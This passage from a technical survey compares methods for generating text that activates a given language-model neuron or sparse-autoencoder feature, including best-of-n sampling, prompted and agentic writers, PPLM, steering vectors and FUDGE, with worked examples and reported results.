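To derive the formula, let $u$ be the share of the generator's texts that score below $x$. For an ordinary draw, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A winner must beat the other $n - 1$ texts, so its $u$ has density $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ over winners. The average of $\log u$ over winners is $-1/n$, which gives the formula. The formula is exact when no two texts tie, and ties can only lower the divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment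 In Large Language Models* (2024) lists this bound for language models whose outputs are ranked by a reward function. The argument depends only on how the reward ranks texts, so it also holds for activations.

At $n = 64$ the bound is 3.17 nats, and each doubling of $n$ adds only about 0.69. To move 20 nats from the language model, a researcher would need more than a billion texts. The gains in activation also usually shrink as $n$ grows. Even when De Schamphelaere and colleagues drew from their trained generator, going from one text to eight raised the average cosine by 0.063, and going from eight to 64 raised it by 0.028.

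The bound can greatly overstate the actual divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives another bound from the probability of the winning text, and this bound stops growing once $n$ is large enough that the batch almost certainly contains the best text. In the toy example, a batch of a million almost always returns D, so the divergence is $-\log 0.001 = 6.9$ nats, while the formula in $n$ gives a bound of 12.8.

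Ties at zero matter more for dictionary features. With the rare feature above, 98% of batches of 64 contain no text that activates it, so the choice among the 64 candidates is arbitrary. As a result, the KL divergence of the output from the language model is only about 0.06 nats, compared with 3.17 if there were no ties. Ranking candidates by the feature's value before the cut-off breaks the ties.

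Best-of-100 in the toy example also diverges more than necessary, at 3.15 nats, while the tilted distribution in the table reaches the same average activation at 2.50 nats. Best-of-n also finishes every text, even when the opening words have already made success unlikely. Sequential Monte Carlo tries to avoid this wasted computation by resampling texts while they are being written.

### Prompting a writer with examples

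The number of samples needed is roughly inversely proportional to the hit rate, so raising the hit rate helps far more than enlarging the batch. If eight in ten texts activate the feature, two samples give a better than 90% chance of at least one hit. An instruction-following language model can often reach such rates when its prompt includes passages that activate the feature. However, its texts then no longer follow its ordinary distribution, and instead reflect what the model inferred the examples have in common.

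*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tests this kind of writer on thousands of dictionary features. For each feature, the researchers took 15 activating passages from 2 million tokens of text. They chose the ten strongest and sampled five more with a preference for high activations. Each passage contained the activating token and the ten tokens on either side. They marked the activating tokens and asked GPT-4.1-mini for new texts that keep what the examples share and vary in the same ways the examples do. Requesting ten texts at once produced more varied results than requesting them separately.

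The researchers call the share of new texts that activate the feature its sensitivity. In Gemma 2 2B, sensitivity averaged 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for dictionaries of a million. For finding activating text, these figures are the writer's hit rate. The rarest features that qualified for the study fired about once in 130,000 tokens, so unguided sampling would have needed over 9,000 texts of 32 tokens for a 90% chance of at least one hit.

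However, the averages come from favourable cases. The researchers kept only features that activated on at least 90% of their own shortened passages, which removed 51% of candidates from the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% from the largest ones. The removed features probably included those that depend on a longer context. Sensitivity also counts any activation above zero, however weak.

When a text fails, either the writer missed the pattern or the feature doesn't activate on all text that fits it. To find out which, the researchers took features with good automatic labels and had people compare single texts with a feature's activating passages, without telling them where each text came from. Raters judged 79% of 62 failed texts indistinguishable from the activating passages, compared with 83% of 24 passages that did activate the feature. So in most of these cases, the feature responds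 to a narrower pattern than its examples suggest. Some failures came from too little preceding text. In about 30% of the generated texts, the token meant to activate the feature had five or fewer tokens before it, and these texts failed more often.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave a language model 16 corpus passages for each of 492 features in Qwen3.6-27B and had it write texts to activate the feature. A single text succeeded 83% of the time, and at least one of eight succeeded for 95.3% of features. If every feature had the same 83% success rate, all eight texts would almost never fail, so the failures must be concentrated in particular features. Rare features were harder to activate, with at least one of eight texts succeeding for 84.5% of the rarest quarter, compared with at least 97.6% of each other quarter. Features that respond to a fixed template were among the hardest, while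 those tied to a topic or a single word were rarely difficult.

The texts were also varied. Eight texts by the prompted writer had a median Vendi score of 3.4 on a sample of 159 features, while the eight strongest corpus passages for each feature scored 2.9 on a larger sample. However, a writer that works from corpus passages is still limited by the gaps in those passages.

### Agents that read the scores and revise

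A prompted language model has no information about which of its texts succeeded unless someone supplies it. Several systems provide this feedback by letting language models write texts, measure the activations and try again. Graham and colleagues also used a prompted GPT-4o as a baseline for their token-swap searches.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such agent, which labels dictionary features. It starts from the ten passages that activate the feature most strongly on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features with automatic labels. A language model proposes several competing explanations (the paper gives both four and ten as the number). For each explanation, the agent writes a text that should activate the feature if the explanation is right, then runs the subject model on the text to measure the actual activation. Based on the result, it accepts, rejects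 or narrows the explanation, or keeps it and tries a different text. Finally, it merges the remaining explanations into one description, which can list several separate triggers.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE's descriptions with Neuronpedia's labels by having a language model write new sentences from each description alone. A sentence counted as a success if it activated the feature at more than half the maximum in the ten starting passages, which is much stricter than counting any activation above zero. They sampled ten features from each of four layers in three language models. Averaged over the 12 layers, SAGE's descriptions succeeded 59% of the time and Neuronpedia's 30%. Results varied widely, from 97% for SAGE in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B to 23% in layer 11 of Qwen3-4B. With only ten features per layer, a few hard ones can change a layer's result substantially.

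The two sets of descriptions differed much less when a language model used them to predict activations on existing passages. A vague label can let a model recognize an activating passage without helping it write one.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, ran SAGE on 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, using about 0.8 million tokens of language-model text per feature. They measured how often texts matching each description activated the feature and how often near misses left it inactive, then combined the two rates into one score. SAGE scored 78.3%, and their own agent scored 91.4% using a similar number of tokens.

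Liu and colleagues also tried starting without corpus passages. They placed each vocabulary token at the start of an otherwise empty text and recorded which ones activated the feature. This is in effect best-of-n over all one-token texts. For a single feature, this scan and the follow-up scans processed 0.59 million tokens, compared with 4.72 million for a pass over the corpus. With this evidence, the agent reached 88.5%, slightly below its score with corpus passages. The scan also found activating tokens that were missing from the available corpus examples. A feature that needs a longer context would stay inactive throughout the first scan, so the agent can add words around the candidate token.

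*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes another agent, which writes 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 matched controls that should not, then revises the feature's label for up to four rounds. A revised label ranked above the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on which language model did the writing. But up to four revised labels were compared with each original. With four revisions, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time by chance if all five labels were equally good. These percentages alone therefore don't show that revision improved the typical label, although it did correct some individual labels.

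### When the description misleads the writer

In early trials for *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, the researchers supplied automatically generated descriptions of the feature along with the example passages, and fewer of the new texts activated the feature. After looking at samples, they attributed the drop to descriptions that were too general and imprecise. Adding a description can make results worse if the model writing the texts relies on it more than on the examples.

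Labels are often too broad. Neuronpedia labels one feature of Qwen3-4B as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". The feature responds to "can't", but its activation was zero when Han and colleagues tested "won't" and "don't". A writer given that label would waste many of its samples on the wrong contractions, and a larger batch would only partly make up for this. A label can also leave out a condition. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe a feature whose automatic label mentioned expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but not that the activating text was informal French. A writer given that label would naturally write in English.

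*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao et al., 2026) measured how much the description matters by applying SAGE's sentence-writing test to descriptions from several sources. Across six layers in three language models, the success rate was 16% to 38% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 19% to 54% for labels written by GPT-5, and 27% to 58% for labels from He and colleagues' own model, which they had trained to prefer descriptions whose texts activate the feature. In one example from Gemma 2 9B, the default label mentioned web development and coding syntax, and a text about an HTML button gave an activation of zero. He and colleagues' label named the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and a text based on it reached 135.5, above the listed maximum of 80.6.

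Text written from a wrong description can also activate the feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines a feature that fires on passages in which someone reasons through a problem. A writer asked for reasoning would probably produce sentences such as "First, I need to...", see high activations and take the label as confirmed. But the feature also fires strongly on text that involves no reasoning, such as a plan for reviewing a novel. It seems to respond to the phrasing of first-person plans. Writing more examples of reasoning would not expose the mistake, because the same phrasing would keep appearing in them. The writer has to produce texts that contain only the phrasing or only the reasoning.

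Besides writing good controls, someone must read the results correctly. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agent configurations the reverse task of finding the feature that best represents a given concept, by writing test texts and using the activations. The agents could design contrasts that ruled out false candidates, but they often misread the measurements. Such a misreading does little harm to a search for activating text, since every text still has its own measured activation, but it can leave the feature with the wrong label.

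## Steering the generator's hidden states by gradient (PPLM)

Before the generator picks each token, PPLM uses the gradient of the target score to change the generator's hidden states. It therefore doesn't need example passages or a description of the feature, whereas a prompted writer needs one or the other and is misled by a poor description. Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM on attributes such as topic, but no published experiment appears to have used it to activate a neuron or dictionary feature. We can only infer how well it would do that from its mechanics and from related work.

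### One token at a time

When a transformer processes a token, each attention layer stores two vectors for it, a key and a value. For a later token, the layer compares that token's query vector with the stored keys to compute a weight for each earlier token, then takes the weighted average of their values. Generation programs keep the keys and values in a cache, $H_t$, to avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token. Earlier tokens influence later ones only through this cache. PPLM edits the cache without changing the model's weights or the text.

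For each new token it does the following:

1. Run the generator on the latest token with the cache $H_t + \Delta H_t$, where the edit $\Delta H_t$ starts at zero.
2. Compute the attribute score, $\log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t)$, where $a$ is the wanted topic or sentiment.
3. Run backwards through the network to find how each number in the edit affects the score, and change the edit accordingly.
4. Repeat the first three steps, three to ten times in all.
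5. Run the generator with the final cache, mix its probabilities with the original ones, and sample a token.

Write $u$ for the gradient of the attribute score with respect to the edit. The update in step 3 is then

$$\Delta H_t^{\text{new}} = \Delta H_t + \alpha\, \frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the gradient is normalized. At $\gamma = 1$, every step has length $\alpha$ regardless of the gradient's size.

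For a topic, the score is the log probability that the next token is in a list of words. For sentiment, the score comes from a one-layer classifier that takes the average hidden state as input, including the state at the next token. That token has not been chosen yet, so PPLM feeds in the average of all token embeddings, weighted by each token's current probability.

Left unchecked, these updates produce unrealistic text. PPLM therefore also penalizes the KL divergence between the edited and unedited next-token probabilities, with a weight of 0.01. The mixing in step 5 is a further restraint:

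$$x_{t+1} \sim \frac{1}{C}\, \tilde{p}_{t+1}^{\,g}\; p_{t+1}^{\,1-g}$$

The edited cache gives $\tilde{p}$, the original model gives $p$, and $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dathathri and colleagues found that values of $g$ between 0.8 and 0.95 work well. At these values, the original model restrains the edit only mildly. Suppose the edited cache gives two tokens a probability of 0.1 each, but the original model gives the first 0.1 and the second 0.0001. At $g = 0.9$, the second token is still about half as probable as the first after mixing.

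Finally, PPLM can write several passages, discard the repetitive ones and keep the one with the best attribute score.

### Results on topic and sentiment

The 2019 experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. Each method generated 420 passages for topics, spread over seven topics and 20 openings such as "The issue focused", and 90 passages for sentiment. Human annotators judged whether the passages matched the target and rated their fluency from 1 to 5, and a separate language model measured perplexity.

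| Target | Method | On target | Perplexity | Fluency | Distinct 3-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | GPT-2 alone | 11.1% | 39.9 | 3.60 | 0.93 |
| Topic | Reranking only | 15.8% | 38.4 | 3.68 | 0.94 |
| Topic | Gradient only | 46.9% | 43.6 | 3.39 | 0.92 |
| Topic | Both | 51.7% | 44.0 | 3.52 | 0.94 |
| Sentiment | GPT-2 alone | 19.3% | 42.1 | 3.54 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment | Reranking only | 41.5% | 44.6 | 3.65 | 0.87 |
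| Sentiment | Gradient only | 39.6% | 41.8 | 2.79 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment | Both | 73.7% | 46.6 | 3.29 | 0.91 |

Reranking did little for topics, but for sentiment it worked as well as the gradient. Dathathri and colleagues explain that GPT-2 often writes positive or negative sentences without steering, so even a small batch contains some of each. A rare feature is more like a topic in this respect, which is a reason to use a gradient. The sentiment results also show that perplexity can miss a loss of fluency. The gradient alone lowered the human fluency rating by 0.75 points, while perplexity improved slightly.

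Editing hidden states also promoted related words that were not on the list, such as "philosophers" in passages aimed at science. In one comparison, PPLM's passages were on topic 48% of the time, against 36% for a simpler baseline that only multiplied the listed words' probabilities.

Large steps cause repetition. Dathathri and colleagues doubled or tripled the step size when the opening and topic were an odd pairing. One passage about a pizza restaurant, steered towards outer space, included the phrase "space for an outdoor space space". Stopping the edits after 20 tokens reduced the repetition. When steering towards a topic, editing only the keys and values of the last five tokens made the text more fluent.

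*Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (Madotto, Ishii and colleagues, 2020) applied PPLM to dialogue. The classifier that guided the generation judged 73% of the replies to be on target, but separately trained classifiers agreed on only 50%. Part of PPLM's measured success was therefore specific to the classifier guiding it. This particular gap disappears when the target is a feature, because the feature's activation is the goal and not a stand-in for something else. Even text that activates the feature unexpectedly is evidence about what the feature responds to.

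### A feature that rises only inside the altered cache

To aim PPLM at a dictionary feature, one would replace the attribute score with the feature's value before the cut-off, $w \cdot h_t + b$. If the generator is also the subject model, editing the cache can raise this value without changing the text, because the value is computed from the hidden state. The score for a list of topic words doesn't have this problem, since it is the probability of writing those words and raising it has to change the text.

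Suppose an attention head gives weight 0.5 to an earlier token, and PPLM edits that token's stored value so that at full weight it would add a vector of length 10 in the direction $w$. If $w$ has length 1, the feature's value rises by 5 even though the text is unchanged. When the model is run on the same text without PPLM's edits, it recomputes its keys and values from the words, so the increase disappears.

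The KL term probably makes this worse. It penalizes changes to the next-token probabilities but not to the hidden state, so the easiest way to get a high score is to raise the feature's activation without changing the predicted words.

A strong edit will usually affect the words too, but those words may not activate the feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) amplified dictionary features of Gemma 2 while the model wrote. One feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary". At medium strength, the model wrote about a teacher. At high strength, it wrote almost nothing but "school" and used "primary" only twice, continuing as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying a feature that detects a pattern can therefore produce what normally follows the pattern rather than the pattern itself.

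To see how common this is, Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma models and listed the 20 vocabulary tokens that each feature's direction points to most strongly. They measured how many of the feature's top activating tokens were on the list, and how much amplifying the feature raised the probability of the listed tokens. In the first half of the layers, the lists tended to match the activating tokens, but amplification hardly promoted the listed tokens. In the last third, amplification tended to promote the listed tokens, but the lists hardly matched the activating tokens. Few features scored high on both measures, and even those could fail to produce the expected text. For example, amplifying a "contact" feature made the model write "lenses" over and over.

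Despite these results, steering might still produce text that activates late-layer features. A feature that promotes "hair" probably fires just before the word, where the model predicts it. Text full of phrases like "her hair" might then activate the feature at "her" when the model re-reads the text without steering. Arad and colleagues counted promoted words in the steered text but did not report activations on re-reading, so this idea remains untested.

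### Making the gradient pass through words

Scoring each finished text with a clean re-read identifies the failures, and reranking by that score discards them. Both steps are easy to add to PPLM, but they can only choose among texts that the gradient has shaped. If the gradient mostly exploits the shortcut, there may be no good texts to choose.

Steering a separate copy of the subject model keeps the original clean, but it does not close the shortcut on its own. A gradient from the copy's own feature would still favour edits that raise the feature inside the copy. The unaltered subject model has to supply the score, by reading what the copy is about to write:

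$$e = \sum_v \tilde{p}_{t+1}(v)\, E_v, \qquad s = w \cdot h^{\text{clean}}(x_{\le t},\, e) + b$$

$E_v$ is the subject model's embedding of token $v$, so $e$ is the same kind of weighted average that PPLM uses for sentiment. The subject model processes the text so far, followed by $e$, with its own unedited cache, so an edit can raise $s$ only by changing the next-token probabilities. The copy could be a different model, as long as it shares the subject model's tokenization.

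With this design, a blend of embeddings may activate a feature that no single token in the blend would activate. Poerner and colleagues addressed this problem by lowering the temperature. The score also covers only the next token, so it gives little help with a feature that takes a whole phrase to activate.

If the score is the activation after the cut-off, an inactive feature has zero gradient, and the update formula divides zero by zero at $\gamma = 1$. Using the value before the cut-off usually avoids this, but full normalization then makes the edit from a faint, noisy gradient as large as the edit from a strong one. For topic words, Dathathri and colleagues instead divided by the largest gradient norm over time, which keeps edits small where a topic word is unlikely and would also suit a rare feature.

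Normalizing the gradient is another reason PPLM doesn't sample from the tilted distribution. At $\gamma = 1$, doubling the feature's scale doesn't change the steps, so no setting of $\alpha$ corresponds to a fixed strength $\beta$. Unlike the image sampler that inspired it, PPLM adds no noise to its steps, so the variety in its texts comes from sampling tokens.

Ordinary generation takes one forward pass per token. With $m$ updates, PPLM takes $m$ forward and $m$ backward passes, plus one forward pass with the final cache and one with the original cache for the mixing. Three to ten updates therefore take 5 to 12 forward and 3 to 10 backward passes per token. Scoring through a clean subject model adds $m$ forward passes, bringing the forward total to 8 to 22, and each backward pass then goes through both models. Reranking multiplies all these counts by the number of candidates.

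Madotto and colleagues found PPLM too slow for conversation. They used it to generate example replies, then trained a set of small extra layers on the replies for each attribute. Generating text with these layers requires no gradients, and external classifiers classified 70% of the resulting replies as having the target attribute, up from 50% for PPLM. The replies were less varied, though, with a distinct 1-gram score of 0.17, compared with 0.24 for PPLM. The training would have to be repeated for each feature.

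### Adding a fixed vector

A cheaper way to alter hidden states is to add the same vector to the residual stream at every token. Such a steering vector needs no gradients and only one forward pass per token. For a dictionary feature, researchers normally use $d$, the direction with which the SAE rebuilds the activation vector. If they also read the feature at the layer they steer, the trap is plain from the algebra:

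$$w \cdot (h_t + \alpha d) + b = (w \cdot h_t + b) + \alpha\, (w \cdot d)$$

With $\alpha = 5$ and $w \cdot d = 0.8$, the reading rises by 4 whatever the text says.

The two directions also have different uses. The encoder's direction $w$ is the right one for measuring the feature, but not necessarily for making the model write about it. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) warns that $w$ may reflect more than the feature itself.

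Tests of feature steering usually measure what the text is about. For example, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 to rate how much more closely steered text relates to the feature's expected concept than unsteered text does. Text can score well on this test even if the feature's activation on it is zero.

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025, *TopK Language Models*) trained models in which reading and writing are more closely tied. Most layers of these models keep only the 64 largest numbers in the hidden state, so single coordinates behave much like dictionary features. Adding a constant to a coordinate that responds to number words turned "Once upon a time" into a long string of "five", "fourteen" and "eleven". That text is barely language. It would very likely activate the coordinate if the model re-read it, but Takahashi and colleagues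 do not report testing this.

The steering strength is hard to set. According to *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025), a strength large enough for one model can be too small for another. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) used steering vectors to generate text for training classifiers, with targets such as toxicity and sycophancy. Stronger steering made the texts less diverse. Only 41 of their 136 configurations produced better training data than prompting, and in the case they show in detail, moderate strength gave the best results. Their vectors represented broad concepts, so a single feature may behave differently, but a strong tilt causes the same loss of variety.

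Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, come closest to combining PPLM with dictionary features. They train SAEs on attention queries and take gradient steps on the feature values, with the model weights frozen. The steps move the values toward the average feature pattern of example texts, such as descriptions of safe paths across a grid, rather than maximizing one feature. Setting the values directly to that average made the outputs less diverse than moving toward it gradually.

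Their choice to edit queries may matter for the trap, because an edited query changes only how much weight each earlier token gets. The head's output is still an average of values that the text produced, whereas an edited value can insert anything. In their measurements, edits to the residual stream disturbed later layers 10 to 100 times as much as edits to queries. Restricting PPLM to queries might therefore narrow the shortcut, although nobody seems to have tried it with a feature as the target.

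### Raising a neuron in a protein model

*Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to raise individual neurons' activations without gradients, but it generates proteins rather than text. The study used two small versions of ESM-2, a model that fills in masked amino acids. The method started from a random sequence and repeatedly masked some positions, replaced the chosen neuron's activation $z$ with $Az + B$ ($A = 10$ and $B = 3$ in the larger model), and sampled new amino acids from the altered predictions. It then kept the sequence with the highest activation.

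The description does not specify whether the activation used to pick the winning sequence came from a pass without the intervention. For a single neuron this is a smaller concern, because $Az + B$ ranks sequences in the same order as $z$ when $A$ is positive. The larger risk is that the activation was measured on the partly masked sequence, since the amino acids sampled afterwards may not sustain it. Measuring the activation again on each completed sequence, without the intervention, would resolve both issues.

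Banerjee and colleagues judged success mainly by the properties of the proteins. Raising neurons labelled for high molecular weight made the sequences heavier, raising those labelled for low weight generally made them lighter, and raising random neurons had no consistent effect. Steering towards a structure was harder. Only one of 100 sequences steered towards a zinc finger, a short motif with a fixed spacing of cysteines and histidines, contained the complete motif. Even that protein would probably not fold, since its estimated folding energy was 172 kilocalories per mole and 5 to 15 is typical. The loop had no counterpart to PPLM's KL term or its mixing with the original probabilities, so little kept the sequences similar to real proteins.

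## Reweighting the next token by predicted activation (FUDGE)

FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation) changes only the probabilities from which the generator picks its next token, so it can raise a feature's activation only by choosing different words. PPLM, by contrast, edits hidden states, so it can raise the activation without changing the text. Yang and Klein (2021) designed FUDGE for attributes such as rhyme and formality. Nobody appears to have published a test of it on a neuron or dictionary feature, and De Schamphelaere and colleagues included nothing like it among their baselines. We therefore have only its mechanics and the older results from which to infer how well it would work on features.

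### From Bayes' rule to a next-token rule

Let $a$ be the event that the finished text activates the feature above some threshold. Ideally, the generator would choose each token as if it already knew that $a$ will happen. Bayes' rule gives that probability:

$$P(x_i \mid x_{<i}, a) = \frac{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\; P(a \mid x_{\le i})}{P(a \mid x_{<i})}$$

The factor $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the generator's ordinary next-token probability. The factor $P(a \mid x_{\le i})$ is the probability that a text beginning with $x_{\le i}$, which includes the candidate token $x_i$, will activate the feature by the time it ends. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so FUDGE multiplies the two factors for each candidate and rescales the products to add up to 1.

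Suppose the target resembles the Pythia-12B neuron that responds to "for example", and the generator is choosing among three tokens. With invented numbers, one step looks like this:

| Next token | Generator's probability | Predicted firing | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| for | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.0120 | 0.55 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.23 |
| rain | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.0048 | 0.22 |

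The word "for" becomes the most likely choice even if the neuron doesn't respond to "for" itself, because "example" often comes next. Yang and Klein saw similar planning when they steered text towards the topic of space. FUDGE generated text about a "mysterious ship". The word "ship" was not on the list of space words, but it led to "Earth", which was.

If the predictions were exact, the factors for successive tokens would cancel, and the probability of a whole text would be

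$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_{<i}, a) = \frac{p(x)\,P(a \mid x)}{P(a)}$$

For a finished text, $P(a \mid x)$ is either 1 or 0. FUDGE would then generate activating texts in proportion to their probability under the language model, as rejection sampling with a threshold does, but without discarding any texts.

Real predictions are not exact, and errors in the small ones distort the new probabilities most. If the predictor predicted a chance of 0.03 instead of 0.01 for "the" and "rain", the new probability of "for" would fall from 0.55 to 0.29. Finding out whether the feature fired still requires a clean re-read of the finished text.

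### Training the predictor

The predictor is a lookahead function, meaning that it estimates from an unfinished text how the finished one will score. To build one for a feature, a researcher could adapt Yang and Klein's recipe:

1. Sample many texts from the generator.
2. Run the subject model on each text and record where the feature fires.
3. Label a text 1 if its activation exceeds the threshold anywhere, and 0 otherwise.
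4. Cut each text after every token, and give each of the resulting prefixes the label of the whole text.
5. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the prefix.

The same opening can appear with both labels. "Bring warm clothes," might continue with "for example gloves" in one sample and with "because it snows" in another. The classifier is given only the opening, so it learns how often such openings lead to an activation, which is the probability needed for Bayes' rule.

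The threshold must be chosen carefully. Thompson and colleagues report that many kinds of prompt activate the "for example" neuron up to a value of 5, and that phrases related to examples dominate only above that value. With a threshold of 2, the predictor would learn mostly about text unrelated to examples.

Step 3 can also use a label that covers only the rest of the text. Yang and Klein did this for topics, predicting whether a word would appear later without counting earlier text, because they wanted passages to stay on topic. For a feature, this label would reward repeated firing, and the predictor might score a text highest when it is already full of the trigger. With the whole-text label, every continuation has probability 1 once the feature has fired, so a perfect predictor would no longer change the language model's next-token probabilities.

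Yang and Klein used recurrent networks as predictors. These networks read text one token at a time and are much smaller than GPT-2. At each step, they evaluated only the generator's 200 most likely tokens. The predictor must share the generator's tokenization, but it works without access to the generator's hidden states or gradients. Writing 420 passages took 15 minutes, compared with a few hours for PPLM. Because of the 200-token limit, the method cannot write a feature's rare trigger, such as "exmaple", unless its tokens are among those candidates.

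### Results on poetry, topic and formality

The 2021 experiments on poetry and topics used GPT-2 Medium. In the poetry task, the model received the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. It had to write a second line in iambic pentameter that rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. The topic task used PPLM's seven topics and 20 openings. Its measure was the number of different related words in a passage, excluding words on the list given to the model.

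| Method | Correct couplets | Related words per passage | Topic perplexity | Topic distinct 2-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 0% | 0.22 | 37.1 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 21% | 0.28 | 24.9 | 0.70 |
| Fixed bonus for listed words | not tested | 0.14 | 33.8 | 0.42 |
| PPLM without reranking | 0% | 0.48 | 43.1 | 0.78 |
| FUDGE | 44% | 0.59 | 40.7 | 0.75 |

FUDGE's couplets were less fluent than GPT-2's unguided lines, with a perplexity of 70.9 against 44.3. PPLM failed because its predictors of metre and rhyme were poor. They took the last hidden layer as input, while FUDGE's predictors took the text itself. Yang and Klein suspect that the hidden layer does not hold information about metre and rhyme in an accessible form.

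On topics, FUDGE's lead over PPLM on the automated score was modest ($p = 0.04$), but human raters saw a larger difference. They judged 74% of FUDGE's passages to be on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's, and rated the two similarly for fluency (4.16 and 4.05 out of 5). Requiring more topic words raised FUDGE's automated score further, to 0.76, but perplexity rose to 56.5.

The formality task was to translate casual Spanish conversation into more formal English. With a translation model already trained on such conversations, FUDGE raised the average formality score from 0.41 to 0.48. BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, changed little, from 22.03 to 22.18. A separate model that rewrote the translations scored 0.97 on formality, but BLEU fell to 9.63 because the rewriting lost much of the meaning. FUDGE had a smaller effect on formality but preserved the content of the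 translations.

Related methods use language models as guides. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, describes GeDi as guiding token selection with generative discriminators, language models that write in a given class and serve as classifiers. *LaPA$^2$* (2025) describes DExperts as contrasting an expert model with an anti-expert. A language model scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, whereas FUDGE's classifier has to evaluate each candidate. One could aim either method at a feature by training the guides on passages that do and don't activate it, but would have to find those passages first.

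FUDGE can also steer text away from an attribute. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) predicts a clickbait score from the unfinished headline and lowers the probability of tokens that raise it. A researcher could penalize predicted activation in the same way to write controls that resemble activating text but leave the feature inactive.

### Rare features leave almost nothing to learn from

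Text that activates a rare feature is much less common than formal sentences. A feature that fires on 1 token in 100,000 appears in about one in 3,100 samples of 32 tokens. Ten thousand samples would contain about three positive examples, far too few to train a classifier.

Yang and Klein faced an extreme version of this problem with poetry, because the 10 million texts they sampled from GPT-2 for training data contained essentially no correct couplets. So they trained separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence endings, each of which had plenty of examples, and added the three log probabilities. This treats the three properties as independent. A feature is hard to split this way because the researcher would have to know its parts in advance.

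A sample of 10 million texts would contain about 3,200 positives for the rare feature. But these are already texts that activate the feature, and most studies need fewer. Training the predictor is then worthwhile only for some further purpose, such as continuing a chosen opening, or if many features can share the computation. One pass through the subject model can record every feature in a dictionary, so all the features can use the same samples. They might also share a predictor. Yang and Klein's topic network took the target word as an input, so a single network covered all seven topics. A similar network could take a feature's direction as its input.

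Searching a corpus is an easier way to get positive texts, but mixing them in equal numbers with negative ones distorts the predictions. For the rare feature, the equal mix multiplies the predicted odds of firing by about 3,100. In the worked example, this raises 0.60 to 0.9998 and 0.01 to 0.97. All three tokens are then predicted to be almost certain to make the feature fire, so reweighting leaves the probability of "for" at 0.02. Dividing the predicted odds by the same factor before using them restores the guidance.

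### Predicting how strongly the feature will fire

A yes/no label treats an activation just above the threshold the same as one five times higher. To favour stronger activations, the predictor can estimate the finished text's activation score. Writing this estimate as $V(x_{\le i})$, the rule becomes

$$p'(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \propto p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\; e^{\beta V(x_{\le i})}$$

Suppose the feature in the worked example has an activation of 8 when it fires and 0 otherwise. Its expected activation is then 4.8 after "for" and 0.08 after either of the other tokens. At $\beta = 1$, reweighting by these expected activations gives "for" a probability of 0.70. The tilted distribution would give it 0.54, because the optimal lookahead function averages $e^{\beta f(x)}$ over possible endings instead of exponentiating the average activation. Sequential Monte Carlo builds on this optimal function.

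*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) uses a similar rule, with a learned value weighted by $\beta$, to write text that a reward model scores highly. It trains the value toward the score of the best text that could follow each prefix, rather than the average. For a feature, that target could be nearly useless if taken literally, because almost any opening can eventually lead to "for example", so "The" and "rain" would look as promising as "for".

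Graded labels can also ease the shortage of positive examples. If the predictor estimates the feature's value before the cut-off, or the cosine similarity with the feature's direction, even samples that don't activate the feature have different labels to learn from. But most of these labels will be low, and interference from overlapping features is strongest at low values. The predictor may become accurate on ordinary text but still miss the rare pattern that activates the feature.

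### Scoring each candidate exactly

Interpretability researchers have mostly skipped the predictor and measured the activation directly. Cardoso and colleagues tested this on dictionary features by adapting BEAST, a beam search method for attacking chatbots. The search keeps a set of promising prompts. For each prompt, it samples several likely next tokens from the subject model and appends each one to form a new candidate. It then runs the model on all the candidates and keeps those with the highest activation. The same pass provides the next-token probabilities for the next step, and the search needs no gradients or training.

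Cardoso and colleagues kept 128 prompts and tried 32 extensions of each, or 4,096 candidates per step. Scoring them all over ten steps requires processing about 225,000 tokens, even without reusing any computation. The 10 million samples for the rare feature's predictor would contain 320 million tokens, so exact scoring takes far less compute for a single feature.

However, it is exact only for the current token and does not predict later activations. If a feature fires on "example" but stays at zero on "for", the search cannot rank "for" above "rain". When all 4,096 candidates tie at zero, a prompt ending in "for" has a 1 in 32 chance of being kept for the next step. Using the value before the cut-off breaks the ties, but a high value at "for" does not necessarily mean that a strong activation will follow.

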